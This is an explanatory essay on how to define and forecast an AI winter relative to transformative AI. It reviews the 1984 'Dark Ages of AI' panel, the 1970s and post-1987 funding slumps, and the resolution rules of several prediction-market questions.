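# Whether an AI winter could come before transformative AI, and how to define and measure one

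## What the question asks

An AI winter is a lasting, field-wide fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and in interest in it. Histories of the field usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Since about 2012 funding and interest have grown strongly, and some researchers and investors now expect AI to transform the world economy within a few decades, or much sooner. Others expect the boom to end before that happens. Both "winter" and "transformation" are less precise than they seem, so people need to define them before they can forecast which will come first.

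### The 1984 panel

Researchers were already using the term "AI winter" in 1984, when Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. Business was good at the time. Large companies were setting up AI groups, Japan's government was funding a "fifth generation" of computers, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had just started its Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

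McDermott asked his audience to suppose that five years later all of it had failed. The vehicles do not work, the DARPA programme collapses, and Japan gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and the other big firms lose interest. The backlash is so bad that nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", after "nuclear winter", the global cooling that some scientists expected a nuclear war to cause. He did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was likely. He wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public so that it would stay unlikely.

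The printed panel discussion does not contain the chain reaction that later accounts often credit to it, in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows them, funders cut back, and serious research stops. That is a reasonable sketch of how a winter might spread, but the panellists disagreed about most of the links. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He expected the trouble to start in big business. Companies, he said, were filling their new AI groups with people, many of whom had done little more than read a book on the subject. When the groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would bypass the DARPA officials who paid for AI research and complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

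John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment would cost the field its funding. He argued that people might misjudge what AI systems could do, how much training it took to build them, how many projects would succeed or how often the finished programs would err, but that in each case they would end up better informed about the technology and would not turn against it. An audience member answered that the companies with the most money did have high expectations, and that they were the ones training their staff from a book and a tutorial. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the companies but thought government funding would hold up or grow. Drew McDermott's worst case was closer to what happened to government funding. Much of that worst case had come about by the end of the decade, as *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM recounts.

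### What can fall in a winter

Drew McDermott feared a loss of funding, while Schank feared "dark ages" in which money was plentiful but the science declined because people left hard problems for start-ups and product work. Schank reported speaking with a DARPA official whose agency had more money for scientific research than researchers to spend it on. So from the start, "winter" could refer to a decline in interest, funding, jobs and research activity, or technical progress, and any of these could boom or bust without the others.

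Public interest can fall while funding holds steady. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a 2023 essay, cites self-driving cars as an example. The cars failed to meet expectations and public interest clearly declined, yet investors put more than $12 billion into the companies in 2021, above the yearly average for the preceding decade. The author reports finding no great data on this, so the case is only suggestive. Funding can also outpace research activity, as Schank's DARPA official found.

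Counting jobs or papers labelled "AI" can miss research that continues under other names. Work on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, continued through the slump of the 1990s under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", because the field had come to reserve the name AI for programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Work can also lose the label during a boom. At the 1984 panel, in the middle of one, an audience member from a very large company said its AI group was already trying to drop the term "AI" to manage expectations.

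DARPA's speech recognition work made good technical progress in the 1980s while other parts of Strategic Computing disappointed, and the agency still scaled back the programme. A downturn can also be limited to some countries. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* notes that AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the field in the United States and Britain was in a slump.

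Most people who use the term "AI winter" take it to include a fall in funding. *The Prospect of an AI Winter* holds that a fall in excitement alone does not make a proper winter. People disagree about whether progress must slow too, and that is easier to discuss with a separate term for each kind of decline. A funding collapse is a large fall in annual spending on AI, and a progress slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which the best AI systems improve. Either term can apply without the other.

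Some of the terms for tracking these come from finance. A drawdown is the percentage by which a series has fallen below its earlier peak. If yearly spending on AI goes from 100 to 160 and then to 120, the drawdown is 25%, even though spending is still higher than at the start. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly data centres and the chips inside them.

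Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and they can fall sharply while the same companies keep building. In the mildest case of a market analysis in Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse*, a 4.5% drop in the capex boom goes with a fall of around 15% in the American stock market and more than 20% in European ones. The fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026 therefore does not by itself amount to a funding collapse.

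Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. It links money to progress because capital spending buys the chips that do the calculations. The link is loose, though, since a company can use new chips to serve customers instead of training a larger model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people then checked and revised. It reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores bunch near the maximum and no longer distinguish between models. Scores that level off near the maximum may therefore mean only that the test has no harder questions.

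### Transformative AI and AGI

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" (TAI) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

He thought this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed version with several ways to qualify:

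- AI systems could do, without human help, all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly.

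Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. They can also give different dates for the arrival of TAI. The condition about jobs depends on what systems can do, and a system might be able to do half the world's paid work for years before employers reorganised to use it. During those years, TAI would have arrived under the detailed definition but not yet under the rough one.

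People also tend to picture too small a change. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blames this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much milder. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The comparison is still hard to apply to a particular case, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale.

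Economic growth offers a firmer test. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) says his colleague Ajeya Cotra used TAI to mean AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson defined explosive growth as growth above 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

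*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) closes a loophole in this by requiring a year's output, after inflation, to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If a disaster cuts output from 100 to 70 and it then recovers to 100, the economy has grown by 43% in the recovery but does not qualify, because it has not passed its old peak. (A drawdown also compares the present with the highest earlier value, but measures a fall instead of a rise.) Statistical agencies can check a test of this kind, but it is so demanding that a world most people would call transformed might never pass it.

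Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is different from TAI, although forecasters often use it as a substitute. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* page distinguishes AGI, which refers to a system's capabilities, from TAI, which refers to its effects on the world. In forecasting, AGI usually means a system that matches people at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, but there are many other definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google's, which requires AGI to be at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", and also describes a profit-based definition, with a figure of $100 billion, from leaked Microsoft and OpenAI documents. Under a profit-based definition, a collapse of the AI market would postpone AGI regardless of what the systems could do.

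In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues deliberately leave out economics. They test whether a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult by scoring it on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The choice of definition can decide whether a system counts as AGI even when nobody disputes the facts. In 2023, a team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but argued over whether it counted.

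TAI could come without AGI. Karnofsky's example is systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but lack many other human abilities. AGI could come without TAI, at least on the growth test. Analysts at RAND compared a simulated economy in which autonomous AI can completely replace human workers with one in which AI only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to economic growth (median 2.6). The analysts present this as an upper bound on the benefits, and even added to ordinary growth, it would leave total growth far below 30%.

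A forecast can depend heavily on which milestone counts as transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines, was 2116. Choosing the later milestone allows 69 more years for a winter to come first.

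### What "before" adds

A winter comes first if it begins before TAI arrives, even if TAI never does. It is also possible that neither happens. AI could become a steady, useful industry that neither collapses nor transforms anything, much as database software did after its boom in the 1980s. The probabilities of a winter first, TAI first and neither must add up to 100%, so doubt about TAI is not by itself a reason to expect a winter.

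Whether a winter comes before transformative AI (TAI) depends on the chances of both, so a forecast of a winter by some fixed date is not enough to answer the question. Suppose, for illustration, that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a winter starts and a 5% chance that TAI arrives. If those chances stay constant and do not affect each other, a winter comes first about half the time. If the yearly chance of TAI is 15% instead, a winter comes first only about a quarter of the time. In reality, the chances affect each other. A funding collapse would leave less money for training compute and could delay TAI, while visible progress towards TAI tends to attract investors and delay a collapse.

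An AI winter that comes before TAI could also come only shortly before it. In a comment on *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, its author conceded that global AI investment could halve and TAI still follow within five years. Because a winter has to last, nobody can be sure of one in its first months, so the order of events may become clear only some years afterwards.

The order matters because it affects how long governments and researchers have to prepare. A winter would probably give them more time to work out how to make powerful systems safe and how to regulate them. The essay's author, who worked on AI governance and expected to be out of a job in a winter, still thought one vastly better than some of the alternatives. The extra time might be hard to use well, because people who had warned that TAI was close would look as though they had fallen for a bubble. They could find it harder to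 get laws passed, even if the danger had only moved back by a decade. But a government that puts off preparing because it is sure the boom will burst will have nothing ready if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues advise planning for a range of futures and settling in advance which observations should force a rethink, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. A long fall in investment would be a natural signal in the other direction, provided that people had agreed beforehand how large and how long it had to be.

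## What happened in the earlier AI winters

The slumps of the 1970s and the late 1980s are the only past cases available for testing a signal of an AI winter. Historians disagree about whether the first was a winter. The second is much better established, but the best funding figures for it stop in 1988, when the decline had barely begun.

### The usual account of the 1970s

Popular histories date the first winter to 1974–1980 and attribute it to a 1966 American report on machine translation, a 1973 British report on AI as a whole, and a US law that limited what the military could fund.

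The field was vulnerable because it had few funders. In the 1960s ARPA, the defence agency that later became DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA gave it to well-connected groups without formal competitive review or asking for specific results. AI also had few products that might have attracted other sponsors.

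Machine translation lost its funding first. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess its progress. In 1966 the panel concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding for the work collapsed. The collapse affected only this one application, and it came eight years before the supposed winter began.

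Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science in Britain, commissioned the British report from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Flowers wanted help judging requests for AI funding, according to *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* by John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and was critical of the report. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill presented his findings as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to reconstruct the commission and found that he worked 39 days at £12.60 a day. Agar also found that the report appeared independent, but the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on its direction. Haigh argues that its purpose was to justify taking money away from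 Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, then the most important in Britain.

According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill approved of using computers to automate factories and to study the brain, and thought both had produced something of value. He objected to the work that was supposed to join them into a general science of machine intelligence, especially robotics. His main technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that plans by searching has to consider sequences of actions. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Theorists were reaching similar conclusions. Many of the central problems in planning, learning and reasoning turned out to be "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that no known method solves every case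 quickly.

Haigh says that Congress prohibited ARPA in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, dates the restriction to 1969. That was the year of the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The earlier date weakens the case for blaming Lighthill, because DARPA would have been under pressure to tighten its AI programme four years before his report appeared. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the agency's computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal budget line, which he had to defend to the Pentagon and Congress.

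### Who lost money

In the United States, robotics was the worst-affected field. Lighthill's report led the Defense Department to set up its own review panel, and DARPA afterwards moved money from robotics to research with a defined military mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built its programme around a mobile robot called Shakey. Peter Hart, one of the researchers there, switched to expert systems when the robotics funding ran out and later co-founded a company to sell them.

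Speech recognition also lost its main sponsor. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and intended to fund another five. Its advisers proposed a target vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. HARPY, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had fully settled beforehand how to run the tests. Some DARPA managers decided that the project had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

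The record is less clear for the three richest laboratories. According to Technology's Stories, ARPA "sobered up" at the start of the decade and began to cut funding. Hans Moravec, who was at Stanford for most of the decade, later recalled talk at DARPA of reducing contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing, to teach researchers a lesson. But the National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", although the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. I wouldn't rely heavily on either account without yearly budgets.

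 The Council worked mainly from published accounts and interviews with the heads of research centres, and Moravec from memory.

In Britain, Michie's laboratory suffered most. Lighthill later denied that his report had damaged Edinburgh. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he claimed that the reorganisation following the report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But he was defending his own work, and a month before the letter, a review for the research council had recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

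### Haigh's case against a 1970s winter

Haigh argues that the first winter never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership had grown by about 23% a year since 1973, slightly faster than before Lighthill's report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by the end one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

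Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age. They recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. He thinks people remember the period as gloomier because any DARPA slowdown hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and researchers from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

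SIGART membership is a poor guide to funding, because a researcher who loses a grant can keep paying dues and a student can join without ever having had a grant. SIGART may also have grown simply because more people were studying computers. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a rise of about 20% a year. Even if that explains SIGART's growth, a field that kept pace with computer science was not shrinking.

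The count of mentions also has a weakness, because a book attacking AI adds as much to it as a book praising it, and several such attacks appeared in these years. Neither series isolates Britain, where the case for a winter is strongest. The idea of a 1970s winter predates the online summaries that Haigh holds largely responsible for spreading it. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) notes that Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, who had both worked through the decade, spoke of one.

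Wilson also describes a rival account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who thought the American cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have an effect because projects that had already been approved were completed first. That delay would explain why membership figures were still healthy in 1978. But the damage should then have appeared by the mid-1980s, when federal funding for AI was rising steeply.

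Haigh's figures make a general loss of interest in the 1970s very unlikely. They do not show how much funding the field lost, and the known cuts affected particular projects and places. On present evidence, the decade does not meet a definition of an AI winter that requires both funding and interest to fall across the field, although Britain alone might.

### The collapse after 1987

Expert systems, which apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists, drove the boom of the 1980s. MYCIN, an early example from Stanford, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and got 69% of test cases right, according to Defense Media Network. The best-known commercial system, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. It started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million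 a year.

Such systems were difficult to maintain. Staff had to rewrite the rules when products and procedures changed, and a program could fail badly on a case the rules didn't cover. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, as Haigh reports in a later column for Communications of the ACM. DEC could probably afford this, since even at $200,000 each, those staff would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings it claimed. Most customers had less to save. They had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it, at wages the boom had pushed up.

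The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. These were expensive workstations with processors built to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI, and MIT researchers had founded two companies to sell them. General-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, soon ran the same software well enough for less money. Hendler counted cheap hardware among the causes of the winter. But customers who switched to Sun workstations had not necessarily given up on AI, so demand for the technology fell less than the collapse of these companies suggests.

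DARPA retreated from AI more slowly than is usually described. In 1983 it announced its Strategic Computing programme, with $1 billion planned over ten years and about 60% going to industry. It chose three demonstration projects: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones, Reagan-era budget cuts added to the pressure, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. That same year Jack Schwartz, who had a low opinion of expert systems, took charge of its computing office and cut AI funding heavily.

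The federal totals that the National Research Council collected do not yet show a fall. They are in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Excluding Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| DARPA's basic AI research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

Total funding grew by 60% in 1986 and by only 2% in 1987, then picked up slightly. DARPA's spending on basic research fell by 18% in 1988, but an increase in its applied spending more than made up for this. An observer with these figures would have noticed that rapid growth had ended, but would have had no reason to announce a funding collapse.

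After 1988 the evidence is patchier. DARPA turned its computing research towards "grand challenges" such as weather modelling, and its information sciences budget, which paid for basic AI research among other things, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. But federal support for computer science research as a whole was still almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council. A common estimate is that companies spent more than $1 billion on AI in 1985, mostly on their own departments. A 1997 review put the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, or about 70% of all commercial AI. These two figures measure different things, so the drop between them is only a rough indication of how much commercial AI declined.

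Interest in AI fell for a long time. In the late 1980s, books mentioned "expert systems" as often as "artificial intelligence". Use of both phrases then fell steeply, and by 2010 mentions of AI were below a third of their peak and still falling. Haigh therefore describes a two-decade slump, whereas popular accounts often end the winter in 1993.

In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh says that everything in Drew McDermott's 1984 worst case had happened by 1989. This is too strong, because Japan's fifth-generation project ran until 1992, some expert-system companies prospered, and DARPA kept funding speech recognition into the late 1990s. South Korea remained the exception abroad. Funding rose there, though Haigh doesn't say by how much.

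AI teaching also held up. In 1988, just as the industry was failing, an ACM task force named AI and robotics one of nine core areas of computer science. American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, though partly because the rules on patenting algorithms changed.

Speech recognition provides the clearest record of technical progress. In the late 1970s, a program that James and Janet Baker developed at IBM could recognize 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1990 their company, Dragon Systems, demonstrated a 5,000-word system for continuous speech on a personal computer, and in 1997 it sold one with 23,000 words. This progress came from statistical methods rather than the approach that had collapsed, which relied on hand-written rules.

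### How the two periods compare

| Measure | 1974–1980 | After 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mixed: cuts in robotics, speech and at Edinburgh; accounts of the richest US laboratories conflict. **Gap:** yearly totals | Fell, but late: US federal total still rising in 1988. Rose in South Korea. **Gap:** federal totals after 1988, Lisp-machine company accounts |
| Membership | Rose: SIGART from 1,241 to 3,500 | **Gap:** SIGART grew well into the 1980s, then a newer society, AAAI, replaced it as the field's hub; no AAAI attendance series |
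| Publications | **Gap:** no count of papers; at least seven textbooks in 1971–77 | **Gap** for the US and UK; rose in South Korea |
| Mentions in books | Rose steadily | Fell to under a third of the peak by 2010 |
| Technical progress | Continued in expert systems and speech; general methods disappointed. **Gap:** no common yardstick | Continued in speech; expert systems disappointed. **Gap:** no common yardstick |

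Mentions in books are the only measure that is clear for both periods, and they suggest a winter after 1987 but none in the 1970s. They would have been little use as a warning, because books take years to write and the decline took two decades. They also count only uses of the field's name, so they would have left out the neural-network research that continued under other labels.

Funding is closer to what most people mean by a winter, but the answer depends on whose money one counts. In 1988 the Lisp machine business had collapsed, while federal AI spending was at its highest level in the series. Membership figures did not reflect the cuts at SRI and Edinburgh, and in the later period a count of SIGART members would have made a move to AAAI look like a loss of interest. This history offers one clear case and one doubtful one for estimating how often winters occur. If a winter also requires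 technical progress to slow across the whole field, even the clear case is hard to prove.

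## Turning "AI winter" into a question that can be resolved

Historians still disagree about the 1970s, but forecasters have to decide what counts as a winter before one happens. They do this with resolution criteria, written rules for judging whether a forecast event has occurred. Small details in these rules can matter a great deal, because people can foresee an event correctly and still lose their bet on a technicality. Bettors have coined a rude nickname for such people, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets.

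### The published rules

Erich Grunewald proposed the simplest rule in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, defining a winter as "a drawdown in annual global AI investment of ≥50%". One year at half the earlier peak or less is enough, regardless of what happens to share prices or the technology. A plateau in investment doesn't qualify. Grunewald thought AI might disappoint people and investment might only level off, but he didn't consider that comparable to the earlier winters. His rule doesn't specify whose investment figures to use or whether to adjust them for inflation.

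A 2020 LessWrong question about whether there would be another AI winter before AGI relied on common usage instead. It defined a winter as "a period commonly referred to as such", for example by Wikipedia. With this definition, the question's writer avoids every hard judgment, but the question measures a period's reputation. The 1970s count as having had a winter because popular histories describe one, regardless of Haigh's figures. The question also has no end date, so it stays open indefinitely if neither AGI nor a winter ever comes.

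In *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the index's value at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters who took part gave a combined forecast of −0.632, and the result was −0.5. A search for the components of the index found nothing, so it is unclear whether −0.5 meant a mild winter or a good year, or whether the forecast was close.

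Most of the newer rules are about an "AI bubble" bursting, and they depend mainly on share prices. Several come from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money:

- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* has two requirements. At least three major financial news outlets must call a sustained downturn an "AI bubble burst", an "AI crash" or something equivalent. There must also be either a fall of at least 30% from the peak, lasting three months, in three leading AI stocks, or two consecutive quarters of lower venture funding and valuations.
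- Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* uses a formula. It requires a fall of at least 35% within ten trading days in the price of an investment fund that tracks the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Tesla).
- Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* accepts a "sustained 20%+ decline from peak valuations" in the same seven stocks during any three months of the year. It also accepts a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 index, if major financial media attribute it to an AI bubble bursting.
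- RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question that a user proposed, looks for a fall of 30% or more in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic".

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when that user wrote the question, and did not have any until November 2026, after those elections.

Other rules are about technical progress. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions, asks whether progress will stall for at least four years on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. It suggests defining a stall as less than 2% improvement in the best score. That could mean two percentage points or 2% of the existing score, which is only one point for a model scoring 50%. A larger problem is that the question runs until some model scores 100%. If the exam's answer key contains a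 few errors, the best score could stay at, say, 95% and count as a stall even while AI improved quickly at other tasks.

Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* resolves yes only if people take significant action to pause AI development and capabilities appear to stop improving for at least 12 months. The criteria don't include funding.

Some people have looked instead for a proxy, a single fact that is easy to check and bears on the larger question. The economist Robin Hanson suggested forecasting whether the number of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would fall by 20% in a year. He chose the topic because people could verify the answer within a year and because it was relevant to other questions he had raised, but he was not predicting a cut. In the comments on *Another AI winter*, a LessWrong post about his suggestion, one reader argued that DeepMind might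 shed applied staff to concentrate on research, which would be little evidence of a winter. Another replied that companies do give up on applications and go back to research in a winter. So even if a 20% cut had been verified, the two might still have disagreed about whether it was evidence of a winter.

The hourly price of renting AI chips is a more recent candidate, and people can already bet on it at Kalshi, another prediction market. Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* reports that the price implied there for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from about $1.70 in March to about $2.75 in the summer. Rental prices respond faster than annual spending figures, but they can also fall because a boom in spending has led companies to install many new chips.

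### The dot-com objection

Readers of Grunewald's essay soon objected that his rule was too easy to satisfy. One guessed that the dot-com crash would have met it, yet nobody calls 2002–2010 an "internet winter", because people used the internet more every year and learned what they could and couldn't profit from. Another pointed out that a recession could cut spending on AI severely while development continued at much the same pace. A third said the slump in cryptocurrencies also fitted the definition, though in that case practical use had fallen along with investment. A 50% rule therefore doesn't distinguish a crash in investment alone from one in which practical use also falls.

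Grunewald agreed that his rule was permissive and said he had deliberately made it so. He was answering William Eden, who had forecast a winter in a Twitter thread, and wanted to show that a winter looked unlikely even under a definition that favoured Eden. He accepted that investment could halve without any "real winter worthy of the name", and said he should have made this clearer.

This is a fair defence for someone arguing that a winter is unlikely. If investment is unlikely to halve, a halving that is also a true winter is even less likely. The defence doesn't help someone arguing that a winter is likely, because their probability would also include crashes like the dot-com one.

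The defence also assumes that every real winter includes a 50% fall, and the last one may not have. DARPA's information sciences budget fell only 37% from peak to trough in the 1990s, and the estimates for commercial AI are too rough to establish whether it fell by half. If someone had asked Grunewald's question in 1987, people could have argued for years about the answer.

### Level, depth and duration

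A rule can use the level of spending or its growth rate. One question in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* uses growth, and resolves yes if the combined capex of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta is at least 30% higher in 2026 than in 2025. If it rose by 25%, the question would resolve no, even though the companies would be spending more than ever.

Growth rates give earlier warning than levels. A rule based on growth would have detected the sudden slowdown in US federal AI funding in 1987, even though funding was still rising a year later. The point where growth rates peak also often matters to markets, even if growth remains healthy, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted in NDTV Profit's *Scandal, Bubble Fears, And A Nearly 14% Drop In Nasdaq* (2026). But every boom slows down eventually, so a rule based on growth would produce many false alarms and works better as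 an early sign than as a definition.

A rule based on levels needs a baseline, usually the highest earlier year. This can give odd results after a steep rise. If spending quadruples in three years and then halves, it meets Grunewald's rule, although the field still has twice the money it had before the rise. People who lose their jobs in the drop will feel that it is a winter, but someone who only wants to know whether researchers can still afford to train large models may disagree.

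The thresholds in the published rules range from 15% to 50%. Share prices move much more than spending does, so a threshold that suits one may be useless for the other. Even for investment, no figure cleanly separates winters from ordinary bad years. Grunewald found that corporate investment in AI fell by 49% from 2014 to 2015, one percentage point short of his threshold, during a period now widely remembered as a boom. For comparison, he cites falls of 24% for solar energy between 2011 and 2013 and 48% for private investment in crypto companies from 2018 to 2019.

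The 2015 fall shows that duration matters at least as much as depth. The creator of Manifold's ten-day rule debated both with traders. He first proposed a fall of 20%, but raised it to 35% after traders told him that 20% was too small because it would only return the fund to its price of three months before. One trader still thought the rule had the wrong time scale, pointing out that after 2000 the Nasdaq index lost at least half its value and took about 15 years to recover. He suggested a fall of 40% from any peak, with no recovery of more than half the loss within a year. A fund that dropped from 100 to 60 would then count only if it stayed at or below 80 for the next 12 months.

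The creator replied that a bubble popping means a quick, large fall, and that he wasn't interested in the whole life cycle of a bubble. That is reasonable for a bet on a crash, but it makes the market a poor guide to a winter. A fund that lost 2% a week would be down 65% after a year without ever losing more than about 4% in ten trading days.

With a long minimum duration, nobody can resolve the question promptly. The user who wrote the RAND Forecasting Initiative question expected that it might take 6 to 12 months for it to be clear that the bubble had burst. A burst just before the November 2026 deadline might therefore not be recognised until late 2027.

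### Geography and cause

Rules based on global investment or global capabilities don't require a decision about which countries matter. But a world total can hide exceptions, such as South Korea in the late 1980s. It can also hide who is cutting back. If a handful of companies do most of the spending, their cuts alone could halve the total while universities, governments and start-ups carried on as before. That would satisfy Grunewald's rule even though the fall was not field-wide.

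The market on a deliberate winter requires a global plateau in capabilities, but the policies that cause it can be local. American restrictions on AI would count only if they stopped progress everywhere. Similarly, a pause by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would count only if nobody else advanced the best systems in the meantime.

The rules differ in how much the cause of a winter matters. Under the ten-day rule, any cause counts, and its creator accepted that new tariffs could trigger it. The press-based rule excludes general economic downturns. The deliberate-winter rule requires an intention to slow AI, and a trader quickly raised a hard case in which China invades Taiwan partly to hold back American technology, and the loss of Taiwan's chip factories brings on a winter. The creator said this might count, that he would have to decide "how deliberate is deliberate enough", and that traders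 shouldn't be very confident of his answer.

The fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026 would also be hard to classify. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 13.6% between 29 October and 20 November. NDTV Profit's account begins with a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but Goldman Sachs had seen companies tied to AI infrastructure losing value since June. One analyst in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) blamed the US midterm elections, in which many places voted on restricting data centres, and doubts about whether the spending would pay off. *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (Bomey, 2026) reported that AI shares fell again on 25 November despite signs of strong growth, so the exclusion for general downturns probably wouldn't apply. But the press-based rule requires "AI sector dynamics", and a scandal at one company doesn't clearly qualify.

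Separating the two will be harder still if AI spending becomes a large part of the economy. A collapse in that spending could cause a recession, and people could then blame the recession for the collapse. A rule is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the cause, which whoever writes up the result can explain separately.

### Who decides

Resolving the question by formula leaves the least room for argument, as long as the data remain available. A human judge can handle cases nobody foresaw, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event. The creator of the deliberate-winter market said at the outset that his resolution was "necessarily" subjective.

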